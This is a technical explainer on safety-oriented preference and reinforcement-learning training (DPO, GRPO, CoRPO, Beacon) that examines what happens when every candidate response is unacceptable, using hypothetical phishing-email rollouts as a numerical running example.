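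The safety training pipeline in *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tests relative quality and acceptability separately. Its "Sufficient Margin Filter" keeps a pair of responses only if they differ enough in risk, and its "Acceptable Winner Filter" keeps the pair only if the preferred response has a risk score below a fixed limit. Suppose two responses have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the required difference is 0.2 and the limit is 0.3. The pair passes the first filter but fails the second, which stops the response with a risk of 0.6 from entering the training data as the preferred one.

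### When both answers in a preference pair are bad

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Pukdee and colleagues describe two common ways to build one from a pool of candidates. Both use the best candidate as the chosen answer, and the rejected answer is either the worst candidate or a random one from the rest. When every candidate is unacceptable, the label "chosen" means only that the answer is better than the rejected one.

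A pair of bad answers is still valid data for a reward model, which is trained to predict which answer is better. Pukdee and colleagues show that a reward model with enough data recovers the correct ranking in a simplified setup where the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. They also find that the quality of the chosen answers matters, and so does which answers they are compared with. Removing every pair of bad answers could therefore make a reward model worse at telling a minor error from a dangerous one.

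The pair is riskier when a developer uses it to train the language model directly. The best-known method for this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a chosen answer A and a rejected answer B, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(A) / π(B)) − log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) ] )

where π(A) is the probability of A under the model in training, π_ref(A) is its probability under a fixed reference model, usually the starting point, β is a positive constant and σ is the logistic function. Training lowers the loss by raising the ratio of π(A) to π(B). The loss contains no term for whether A is acceptable, and the absolute probability of A can go either way.

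This example uses two phishing emails, a vague one (A, chosen) and a detailed one (B, rejected), with β = 0.1. Real emails have far smaller probabilities than those in the table, but the ratios work the same way.

| | Vague email A | Detailed email B | A divided by B | All other outputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 2% | 2 | 94% | 0.69 |
| Possible result 1 | 8% | 0.4% | 20 | 91.6% | 0.58 |
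| Possible result 2 | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 97.9% | 0.58 |

DPO scores the two results equally. In result 1, the model writes phishing email A or B more often than before (8.4% of the time, up from 6%), and in result 2 it does so less often (2.1%). Even result 2 might not be safer, because the probability taken from A and B could go to refusals or to other phishing emails, and the pair contains no information about which of those is better.

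The chosen answer often does become less likely in practice, an effect known as likelihood displacement. When Cherednichenko and Klypa trained Gemma-2, the probability of the preferred responses fell clearly under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant for safety training. They treat this as a defect because it often goes with worse outputs. If both answers are phishing emails, a fall in the probability of the chosen one would be welcome, but a developer can't rely on this defect to make the model safe.

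Fixing the defect could even make these pairs more harmful. Suan, the method Cherednichenko and Klypa propose, penalizes changes in the probability of either response from its starting value. This protects good chosen answers, but if the chosen answer is a phishing email, it also helps keep that email about as likely as it was at the start.

Many pipelines also fine-tune the model on chosen answers before they use the comparisons. Dong and colleagues did this with 112,000 chosen responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences. This stage doesn't use the rejected answers, and its loss directly raises the probability of the chosen ones, so a bad chosen answer does the same damage as a bad winner in RAFT.

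### Removing or relabelling unsafe pairs

Pairs with two unsafe responses can make up much of a safety dataset. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a popular public dataset for safety training. The model labeled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. The chosen response is supposed to be the safer of the two, so the rejected response in most of those pairs is presumably unsafe too. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which excluded at least 82.2% of the pairs. They trained every method they compared on the cleaned data, so their results do not show how much the cleaning helped.

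Other methods change the labels. C-DPO, as described in *BSO* (2026), reorders each pair by reward minus a penalty for harm, which can put a safe answer ahead of a more helpful unsafe one. But when both answers are unsafe, it still puts one first, so relabelling alone leaves the pair in the training set.

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines relabelling with removal. It starts from pairs labelled for helpfulness, with a separate label showing whether each response is safe. The paper compares this method with ordinary DPO and with DPO-SafeBetter, which is DPO trained on a filtered dataset.

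| Pair in the original data | Ordinary DPO | DPO-SafeBetter | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response chosen | keep | keep | keep |
| Unsafe response chosen over a safe one | keep | remove | swap the labels |
| Unsafe response chosen over another unsafe one | keep | remove | remove |

In their slides, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety for SafeDPO, but also more conservative behavior. They compare it with DPO-SafeBetter to argue that filtering alone is not enough. Both methods remove pairs with two unsafe responses, so the comparison does not show the effect of removing those pairs. The results can differ because SafeDPO also swaps the labels on mixed pairs and adds an extra margin between safe and unsafe responses. Comparing ordinary DPO with DPO-SafeBetter does not isolate the effect either, because the filter removes two kinds of pair at once. An experiment that removed only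 the pairs with two unsafe responses would isolate it.

The mathematical case for removing pairs in which both responses are unsafe is that the ideal model gives unsafe responses a probability of zero, so their order doesn't matter. The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum total probability for every prompt, so it doesn't cover prompts with p = 0. Even when p is above zero, removal affects hard prompts most. By the formula for failing pools, two independent responses are both unsafe with probability (1 − p)², so the rule removes 25% of the pairs for a prompt at p = 0.5 and 90% at p = 0.05.

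Results from Cherednichenko and Klypa suggest that removing pairs in which both responses are unsafe may not be essential for safety. They trained eight families of models on PKU-SafeRLHF with several methods and tested them with malicious prompts. Ordinary DPO, which has no rule for removing these pairs, was among the safest methods, as was SafeDPO. Models trained with either method also refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. If the training data resembled the data Kumar and colleagues audited, DPO made models safer even though many of the chosen responses were unsafe, perhaps because the models learned to avoid the worse response in each pair. This evidence is indirect, because DPO and SafeDPO differ in other ways and neither group tested the effect of these pairs alone.

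### The "neither response is valid" label

Raters comparing two responses can report that both are unacceptable if the form has an option for it. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters compared two responses to each prompt, choosing from seven options. Six recorded which response was better and by how much, from −3 to 3 with no zero, and the seventh, coded −100, was "Neither response is valid". Wang and colleagues left out an option for equally good responses because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences.

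Their guidelines illustrate the seventh option with a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One response says 8pm and the other says 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving time. Without the seventh option, a rater would have to choose one of the wrong times, and a pipeline could then use it as a preferred answer.

However, the guidelines reserve the label for egregious problems. Raters should still choose a winner if both responses basically do what the prompt asked, or if one is misleading and the other is simply wrong. The winner of a pair without the label can therefore still be unacceptable.

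Wang and colleagues excluded the −100 ratings from the final data. Fewer than 10% of the samples ended up with under three usable ratings, partly because of this exclusion and partly because raters skipped some tasks. This suggests that a pair could stay in the dataset after losing one of its ratings, in which case the remaining raters' preference would hide the objection. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a stricter rule for a larger successor dataset, under which a single "neither" verdict removes the whole sample. They attribute this rule to the earlier dataset.

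Dropping these verdicts makes sense for Bradley–Terry training, which needs a winner and a loser. But "neither" is the only one of the seven options that compares the responses with a standard, and that kind of evidence gave the zero in Rho and Lee's reward model its meaning. Removing whole samples also makes the dataset easier, because it loses the prompts that neither model answered acceptably.

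The original HelpSteer2 dataset contains some of the lost information. Raters graded each response separately for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness before comparing the two, and the dataset includes those grades. A developer could use them to find pairs in which both responses scored badly, although a low correctness grade is not the same as a rater's judgment that neither answer is valid.

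## When bad rollouts receive different rewards, the least bad is reinforced

Rejection sampling trains a model only on the answers a pipeline keeps, while reinforcement learning also uses the bad ones. The model writes several complete answers to a prompt, called rollouts, and training makes each one more or less likely depending on its reward. Popular methods compare each rollout with the others for the same prompt, so if all of them are bad but some are worse than others, training can make the least bad one more likely.

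### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. DeepSeek later used it on a larger scale to train its R1 model, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. For each prompt, an update has four steps:

1. The model writes a group of G rollouts.
2. A judge gives each rollout a reward rᵢ.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rollout's advantage, Aᵢ.
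4. Training raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the push.

As a formula, step 3 is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The baseline is the number subtracted from the reward. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network that predicts the reward and is often about as large as the model. GRPO avoids the need for that network by using the group's average reward, but a positive advantage then means only that a rollout scored above its group's average.

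Unless all the rewards in a group are equal, the highest one is above the average. The best rollout therefore gets a positive advantage even if the judge marked every rollout as a failure.

### How normalization magnifies small differences

Suppose a model writes four phishing emails, and the judge gives three of them a reward of −2.0 and the fourth −1.9. The average is −1.975 and the standard deviation is about 0.043.

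| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails A, B and C | −2.0 | −0.025 | −0.58 |
| Email D | −1.9 | +0.075 | +1.73 |

If D had been a refusal with a reward of +1, its advantage would also have been +1.73. When a group contains only two different rewards, the size of the gap between them cancels out, so the advantages depend only on how many rollouts received each one. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the advantage of the better rollouts as √(n⁻/n⁺), where n⁺ is the number of better rollouts and n⁻ the number of worse ones. A single better rollout gets √3, or 1.73, in a group of four and √7, or 2.65, in a group of eight.

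D's exact advantage depends on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by G, as in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), gives 1.73, while dividing by G − 1 would give 1.5. *OR Else* also sets a minimum for the standard deviation to avoid dividing by almost zero. A minimum of 0.5, for example, would reduce D's advantage to 0.15.

A lead of 0.1 could easily come from a judging error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that noise in the judge's rewards can flip the sign of an advantage, most often for rollouts close to the group average. If the four emails are equally harmful and the judge's errors are random, then which email GRPO reinforces is also random.

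Removing the division helps when rewards are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, with a Bradley–Terry-style reward model, removing the division from GRPO raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On maths problems with exact rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also reports that training improved faster without the division, which gives similar advantages to rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 and to rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. Neither experiment isolated groups in which every rollout was unacceptable.

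Without the division, D's advantage falls from 1.73 to 0.075, but it stays positive. The advantage can be large even without the division: if the rewards were −10, −10, −10 and −2, the last email would get +6. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) recommends, for image models, a filter that drops prompts with little variation in reward. That filter would remove the original group of emails but keep this one.

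### CoRPO and its minimum baseline

Garg and Venkatesh (2025), in *The Peril of Preference*, a paper they revised in 2026, argue that GRPO's baseline is wrong for rewards with several levels of failure. They define a failed rollout as one with a negative reward. GRPO gives it a positive advantage whenever

average reward of the group < reward of the failed rollout < 0

Their example comes from training a model to check code. The model reads a programming problem and two solutions, then rates each solution −2, −1, 1 or 2 for how likely it is to be correct. In one rollout, it rated the correct solution −1 and the incorrect one 1, and received a reward of −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so this wrong verdict got an advantage of +0.125. Seven rewards of −1 and one of −2 would produce that average, in which case GRPO would reinforce seven wrong verdicts out of eight.

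Garg and Venkatesh then examined one batch from early in training, which had 64 prompts with eight rollouts each. Failures with a positive advantage made up 18% of the rollouts, or about 92 of 512. Some of these may come from groups that also contained a correct verdict, since a few very low rewards can pull the group's average below the reward for a milder failure. The share would probably be lower later in training, when the model makes fewer mistakes.

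Their remedy, Correctness Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), stops the baseline from falling below a correctness threshold:

baseline = max(lowest acceptable reward, average reward of the group)

CoRPO uses the average reward or the threshold as its baseline, whichever is higher. Failures score below the threshold, so they always get negative advantages. With a threshold of 0, the wrong verdict in the example gets −1 instead of +0.125. When the average is above the threshold, CoRPO uses the same baseline as GRPO.

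Garg and Venkatesh also tried using the threshold as a fixed baseline. That keeps failures from getting positive advantages too, but it continues to reinforce every answer above the threshold, even when the model can already do better. Switching to the average trains the model to improve on answers that are merely acceptable.

With a threshold of 0, the four phishing emails get advantages of −2.0, −2.0, −2.0 and −1.9. CoRPO's formula does not divide by the standard deviation. Doing so here would change the advantages to about −46 and −44, so a developer who raises the baseline needs to check how the software normalizes advantages.

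The threshold also needs rewards on an absolute scale. The code-checking rewards have one because the developer knows which solutions are correct, but a reward model trained only on comparisons does not. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, trained a translation judge that scores all the candidates for a sentence together. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 70.1% of pairs correctly when it scored the whole group together, compared with 56.2% when it scored each translation separately. However, Yang and colleagues note that the scores "do not map to a global absolute scale", so a fixed threshold could not separate good translations from bad ones.

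### Mixed results on a code-checking task

Garg and Venkatesh trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with both methods on coding problems and tested it on coding and maths. They measured pass@16, the share of problems on which at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Test after training on coding | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, all items | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Maths, all items | 88.8% | 90.1% |
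| Hard coding items, midway through training | 87.0% | 75.6% |
| Hard coding items, end of training | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Hard maths items, midway through training | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| Hard maths items, end of training | 78.8% | 81.2% |

CoRPO did slightly better on maths, which the models had not trained on, and slightly worse on coding. The overall differences could easily be chance, since they amount to about two of the 157 maths items and one of the 196 coding items. The clearest difference is that the model trained with CoRPO learned hard coding items more slowly at first and later almost caught up.

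Pass@16 is also a lenient measure for this task, because a model that chose solutions by coin toss would be right at least once in 16 attempts on nearly every item. In a separate comparison of rating scales, CoRPO's average accuracy over the 16 attempts was only 56% on coding.

An earlier version of the experiment included pairs in which both solutions were wrong, so the model checking them had no acceptable candidate. Pass@16 on these pairs was 50% with GRPO, 56% with CoRPO and 64% with the fixed baseline. This suggests that an absolute threshold in training might help a model recognise when every option is wrong. But the test had only 98 pairs, including those with two correct solutions, so CoRPO's six-point gain over GRPO amounts to about three pairs.

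None of these tests measures whether CoRPO makes a model less harmful. The task was to verify solutions, and a model that chooses between two will usually produce some correct verdicts. But a model that always complies with phishing requests may never produce a refusal for training to reinforce.

### Why a constant baseline does not change the average update

Garg and Venkatesh are right about which rollouts get a positive advantage, but their proposed explanation, that GRPO therefore teaches the model to fail, conflicts with a standard result in reinforcement learning.

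Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, and r(y) its reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all outputs. Its gradient, the direction in which training should move the model's parameters to increase the reward fastest, is

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y)

because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y). The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so training can estimate it from samples. Subtracting a constant baseline b from every reward changes this average by

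−b Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = −b Σ ∇π(y) = −b ∇ Σ π(y) = −b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of a model's outputs add up to 1, so training cannot make every output less likely at once. Subtracting the same amount from every output's reward does not change the average update.

GRPO's baseline is not constant, because the group average includes the rollout's own reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that this only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G, provided that each reward depends only on its own rollout and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation. For a group of four, the average update is three-quarters as long and points in the same direction.

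CoRPO's baseline also depends slightly on the sample. In a group of eight, raising one rollout's reward by 1 raises the group average by 1/8 and raises CoRPO's baseline by no more than that. If one failure has a reward 1 point higher than another, its expected advantage is therefore at least 7/8 higher. CoRPO gives both failures negative advantages, but its average update favours the less bad one almost as much as GRPO's does.

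For example, suppose a model responds to a phishing request with a detailed email 60% of the time (reward −2), a vague email 39% of the time (reward −1) and a refusal 1% of the time (reward +1). The average reward is −1.58. Assume the model stores a separate score for each output and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which gives higher-scoring outputs higher probabilities. The table shows how much one sample changes the scores of the vague email and the refusal, with a step size of 1.

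| Sampled output | Vague email, baseline 0 | Vague email, baseline −1.58 | Refusal, baseline 0 | Refusal, baseline −1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed email (60%) | +0.78 | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.004 |
| Vague email (39%) | −0.61 | +0.35 | +0.01 | −0.006 |
| Refusal (1%) | −0.39 | −1.01 | +0.99 | +2.55 |
| Weighted average | +0.23 | +0.23 | +0.026 | +0.026 |

With a baseline of 0, sampling the vague email lowers its score. But the model samples the detailed email more often, which lowers the detailed email's score and raises the vague one's. The average change is the same with either baseline. The vague email gains because its reward is higher than the average, whether or not its advantage is ever positive.

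In this example, always refusing earns the highest expected reward, so the early gain for the vague email may not last. If the model had zero probability of refusing, its best policy would be to write the vague email every time, under either baseline.

### Where the baseline still matters

Because training uses a limited number of samples, its path can differ a lot from the average. In the phishing example, 96% of groups of four contain no refusal. If training subtracts the group average, the advantages add up to zero, so the refusal's score does not change in those groups. With a baseline of 0, it rises slightly in each of them. Subtracting the group average makes up for this by raising the score much more in the rare groups that do contain a refusal, but training could settle on the vague email before enough of those groups appear.

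Earlier work on simpler problems supports this concern. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows that a low baseline makes a learner more likely to repeat whatever it just tried, while a higher one can slow learning but makes the learner less likely to get stuck. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) also attributes much of a baseline's benefit to making updates less aggressive. CoRPO's slow start on hard coding items fits this pattern, though one comparison between two training runs is weak evidence of the cause.

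Small groups also make the average unreliable. *MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) found that with two or four rollouts, advantages often had a different sign than they would have had with an average over 128 rollouts. Replacing the average with the median raised a small model's accuracy on school maths problems from 78.9% to 83.5% when two rollouts per prompt contributed to each update. But the median is still a relative baseline. In a group of five failures with four rewards of −2.0 and one of −1.9, the median is −2.0, and only the least bad rollout has a positive advantage.

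Normalizing rewards by each group's standard deviation can change the average update. It gives a group with trivial reward differences about as much influence as one with large differences, so training no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. The proof that subtracting a constant baseline leaves the average update unchanged does not cover this division.

Clipping matters when a developer updates the model several times on the same rollouts. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it (a token is a word or part of a word). With a typical clipping limit of 20%, a positive advantage stops raising a token's probability once it reaches 1.2 times the original, and a negative advantage stops lowering it at 0.8 times. Raising the baseline can turn a positive advantage negative, so that the lower limit applies instead of the upper one.

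The proof also assumes that the rollouts come from the current model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) discuss how the baseline can affect the result when the rollouts come from a different model. Neither off-policy rollouts nor clipping explains the CoRPO results, because Garg and Venkatesh made only one update per batch.

The proof also fails if a rollout's reward depends on the rest of its group. For example, a judge might reward each rollout with the share of its groupmates that it beats. The average reward is then always one half, so a correctness threshold can't distinguish four phishing emails from four excellent answers. Gao and colleagues show that GRPO amplifies such win rates by a factor of G/(G − 1), or 4/3 for a group of four, even though no change in the model can raise their average.

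### What a raised baseline can repair when every sample fails

Raising the baseline stops training from directly increasing the probability of the least bad rollout. It also moves probability towards outputs the model did not sample, but gives no information about which of those are acceptable.

In the softmax model, each unsampled output's score rises in proportion to its current probability. With a threshold of 0, the advantages of the four phishing emails add up to −7.9, so the score of a refusal with a probability of 1% rises by 0.079, while that of another phishing email with a probability of 20% rises by 1.58. If the model almost never refuses, pushing down these four emails mostly makes it write different phishing emails.

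Real language models share parameters between outputs, so the result could be better or worse. Lowering the probability of four phishing emails might also suppress similar ones, or damage harmless emails that use the same phrases. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis showing that a single negative update moves probability to alternatives the model already favours. In the paper's own GRPO experiments, negative updates did not steadily move the model towards any particular answer. They worked against the positive updates, which may help the model keep exploring.

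A raised baseline is therefore most useful when the model sometimes produces acceptable outputs and needs to keep exploring until it samples one. If the model never produces any, the developer has to get acceptable outputs from another source or make them easier for the model to reach.

### When a less bad attempt is useful progress

The best argument for reinforcing the least bad rollout is that rewarding progress towards acceptable outputs can make them easier to reach. A program that passes nine of ten tests is still broken, but it may be much closer to working than one that passes none, and giving both the same reward would discard that information.

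*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) provides strong evidence for this on programming tasks that the starting model never solved in repeated attempts. Training first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. After this stage, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but that was enough for training to switch to rewarding only complete solutions. After about 450 more steps with little visible progress, the model discovered the key strategy and eventually solved nearly all the tasks.

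A similar experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) used a reasoning problem on which the base model had about a 0.5% chance of producing the target solution. Training failed when only complete solutions earned a reward. Rewards for correct intermediate steps raised the success rate to nearly 50%, and rewards that grew exponentially with each step raised it above 90%.

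The same paper also shows how partial credit can fail. A deliberately weakened version of the model raised its average partial reward to about 0.6 but never produced a complete solution. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a reward-shaping method and methods for crediting individual steps and encouraging varied answers all failed on a graph-search task that the model had never solved, but adding easier versions of the task worked.

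As with rejection sampling, partial credit helps if attempts with higher rewards make an acceptable output more likely later. Developers can check whether this is true before training. For example, *ExpRL* (2026) used a judge with access to a reference solution to score unfinished maths solutions, then compared the scores with how often those solutions led to a correct answer. The scores were noisy but broadly tracked eventual success.

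Harmful outputs often fail this condition, since a model that learns to write vaguer phishing emails may never learn to refuse. If the reward accurately measures harm, each email could still do less damage, even though it remains unacceptable.

Failures can receive partial credit without receiving a positive advantage. CoRPO penalizes a near miss less than a serious failure, so its average update still favours the near miss. A positive advantage might speed up learning from partial successes, or it might make the model settle on them too early. The partial-credit experiments do not show which, because they varied the reward and not the baseline.

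## When all rollouts receive the same failing reward

GRPO can reinforce the least bad of several bad rollouts only if their rewards differ. Many training setups use a reward with two values, such as 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. If all eight rollouts are phishing emails, each gets 0, and the reward has no effect on the update.

If every rollout in a group gets the same failing reward r, the group's average is also r, and subtracting it leaves 0 for each rollout. The standard deviation is also 0, so the software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and every advantage is 0. Eight refusals that all get a reward of 1 also have advantages of 0. The model needs to change in the first case and not in the second, but GRPO's reward term is the same in both. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this problem advantage collapse.

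### How often groups collapse

With a two-valued reward, GRPO learns only from groups that contain both acceptable and unacceptable rollouts. If each of G independent rollouts is acceptable with probability p, then

P(mixed group) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the chance that every rollout is acceptable and the chance that none is.

| Chance that one rollout is acceptable | Mixed groups, 8 rollouts | Mixed groups, 16 rollouts |
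|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |

The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so a model that answers a prompt safely 95% of the time gets as few mixed groups as one that does so 5% of the time. The safer model has much less left to learn, however.

Groups in which every rollout fails are common. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems with 16 rollouts per problem. All 16 were wrong in nearly 45% of groups early in training and in about 35% at the end. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Train Less, Learn More*, report that more than 35% of problems had no correct rollout in their runs with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models.

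### Unsafe answers that persist and diversify

The most detailed evidence on safety training comes from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (October 2026). Chen, Zhang and colleagues first applied ordinary GRPO to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using harmful prompts and a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for unsafe ones. In about half of the groups of eight responses, every response was unsafe. If the chance of a safe response, p, were the same for every prompt, it would be about 8%, but some prompts probably almost never got a safe answer.

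On the hard prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high while the answers became more varied, a pattern Chen and colleagues call unsafe diversification. They measured variety with semantic entropy, which is higher when answers are spread over more distinct meanings.

Their explanation involves two other terms in the training objective. A KL penalty keeps the model's probabilities close to those of a fixed reference model, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability over more outputs. Neither term depends on whether an answer is safe, and both keep working when the advantages are zero. With weights λ_KL and λ_H, the model that maximizes these two terms is

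π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α, where α = λ_KL / (λ_KL + λ_H)

Chen and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 1, so α is ½. Each output's probability is then proportional to the square root of its probability under the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes four phishing emails with probabilities of 81%, 9%, 9% and 1%. The square roots are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which become 56%, 19%, 19% and 6% after rescaling. The model now writes more varied phishing emails, but it doesn't write fewer of them.

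The result depends on strong assumptions. The proof covers only a "locally reachable" set of outputs that are all unsafe and all receive the same reward, so it assumes that unsafe answers persist and shows only that they spread out. If the output at 1% were a refusal, the same formula would raise it to 6%, and the entropy bonus would make the model safer. The explanation also requires an entropy bonus, which many versions of GRPO don't have. None of the study's ablations (runs that leave out one part of a method) removes the bonus, so the experiments don't test this cause directly.

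### Training on a safe reference response

For each harmful prompt, Chen and colleagues' method, Beacon, adds a second training term that raises the probability of a safe reference response, including its reasoning. This term doesn't depend on comparisons within the group, so it still works when all eight rollouts are unsafe. It also helps when unsafe rollouts get slightly different rewards and the least unsafe one has a positive advantage.

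Beacon makes three other changes:

- It pairs the rollouts with the highest and lowest advantages, then the next highest and next lowest, and trains on only the 75% of pairs with the largest gaps.
- It rewards answers to harmful prompts for safety alone, and answers to harmless prompts for usefulness and honesty as well.
- It keeps the model close to its original behavior on harmless prompts.

The table shows the average safety error, the mean of four rates: harmful answers on three benchmarks and needless refusals on a fourth. Beacon takes its training data and reference responses from ThinkSafe, an earlier method that uses supervised fine-tuning.

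| Model | Before training | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58% | 24.94% | 5.05% | 1.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57% | 15.52% | 4.50% | 1.88% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.73% | 24.69% | 29.46% | 16.26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.10% | 16.12% | 19.09% | 6.27% |

Beacon had the lowest average error on all four models. For Qwen3-8B, GPT-6 also put Beacon's error at 2.10% and human raters put it at 1.94%, close to the 1.88% from the main classifier. Beacon also raised every model's average score on four reasoning benchmarks.

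The contrast on Qwen3-4B, 24.94% against 1.69%, makes ordinary GRPO look worse than it usually was. Qwen3-4B was the only one of the four models that GRPO made less safe on average, and the whole increase in error came from one benchmark, StrongREJECT, where harmful answers rose from 8.31% to 31.95%. GRPO lowered the error on the other three models by between 4 and 23 points, presumably by learning from the groups that did contain a safe answer.

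The ablations on Qwen3-8B help separate the reference response from the other changes.

| Training method | Average safety error | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 15.52% | 2.00% |
| Pair filter only | 5.16% | 10.20% |
| Pair filter and reference response | 2.36% | 14.40% |
| Beacon without the reference response | 4.68% | 1.60% |
| Beacon without the pair filter | 5.42% | 1.40% |
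| Full Beacon | 1.88% | 1.20% |

Adding the reference response, a safe answer shown to the model, lowers the error by 2.8 points, both when the pair filter is the only other change and when all three changes are present. Without the reference response, Beacon still reaches 4.68% error, so the other changes account for about 11 of the 13.6 points between GRPO and Beacon.

The size of the filter's effect is puzzling, because the filter only drops a quarter of the pairs and adds no information about safe answers. The table is also inconsistent, since one row lists a 14.40% rate of needless refusals, which alone would bring the average over four benchmarks to at least 3.60%, but gives that average as 2.36%. The ablations suggest that adding the reference response helps, but they are weak evidence of how much each component contributes.

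ThinkSafe provides separate evidence that safe examples help. Supervised training on safe responses, without reinforcement learning, cut the error on both Qwen models to about 5%. It did worse than GRPO on the two DeepSeek models, so safe examples alone are not always enough.

### Discarding the group or sampling more

Many developers discard groups in which all rewards are equal. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Dropping a failing group means that training never reinforces its bad answers. In a setup like Chen and colleagues', it should also stop the entropy bonus from acting on the dropped groups.

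Discarding groups in which every rollout fails requires extra sampling. If a share f of all groups fails, filling a batch takes 1/(1 − f) times as many prompts, or about 1.8 times as many at 45%, before counting the wholly correct groups. The hardest prompts also contribute nothing, as when a filter removes them from rejection-sampling data.

Zhang, Han and colleagues developed AERO, which samples more rollouts for problems where every attempt has failed. It starts with eight rollouts per problem. If all eight are wrong, it generates two more at a time until one is correct or the budget runs out. The extra sampling raised the share of problems with at least one correct rollout by 26%. AERO used about 48% less computing power than GRPO and matched or slightly improved its accuracy, though part of the saving came from training on fewer rollouts.

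When p is so close to zero that nearly every group fails, discarding groups or sampling more leaves little to learn from. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a 2-billion-parameter model in which 98% of groups failed completely. Ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a success rate of 0.0%, compared with 60.6% when the paper's method was added and the number of rollouts stayed the same.

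Their method asks the model, before it starts a task, to predict what could go wrong. After the attempt, a copy of the same model predicts again with access to the attempt and the correct solution or answer. Training moves the first prediction towards the second. Like Beacon's reference response, the correct solution comes from outside the group, so it can guide training even when every rollout has failed.

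### Penalizing every failure

A developer can also make failing groups contribute to training by giving every failure a negative advantage. The PSR-NSR method, for example, uses fixed advantages of −1 for a wrong answer and +0.1 for a correct one. Nan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *NGRPO* that this can make training collapse. In one of their runs, the number of problems the model solved every time fell sharply while wrong answers surged. They also cite earlier experiments in which a simpler algorithm did much worse when it kept groups in which every answer was wrong and didn't normalize the advantages.

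Nan and colleagues' own method penalizes failing rollouts by adding an imaginary rollout with the highest possible reward to the group before computing the advantages. The imaginary rollout has no output, so its reward affects only the average and the standard deviation.

Take eight rollouts with a reward of 0 and an imaginary reward of 1:

- The average of the nine rewards is 1/9, or about 0.111.
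- The standard deviation is √8/9, or about 0.314.
- Each real rollout gets an advantage of (0 − 0.111) / 0.314, or about −0.35.

In general, each rollout in a group of G such failures gets −1/√G. The table compares the total push in each direction under the three methods.

| Group of eight | GRPO | Fixed values | Imaginary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong: total upward push | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All wrong: total downward push | 0 | −8 | −2.83 |
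| One correct: total upward push | +2.65 | +0.1 | +1.87 |
| One correct: total downward push | −2.65 | −7 | −3.74 |

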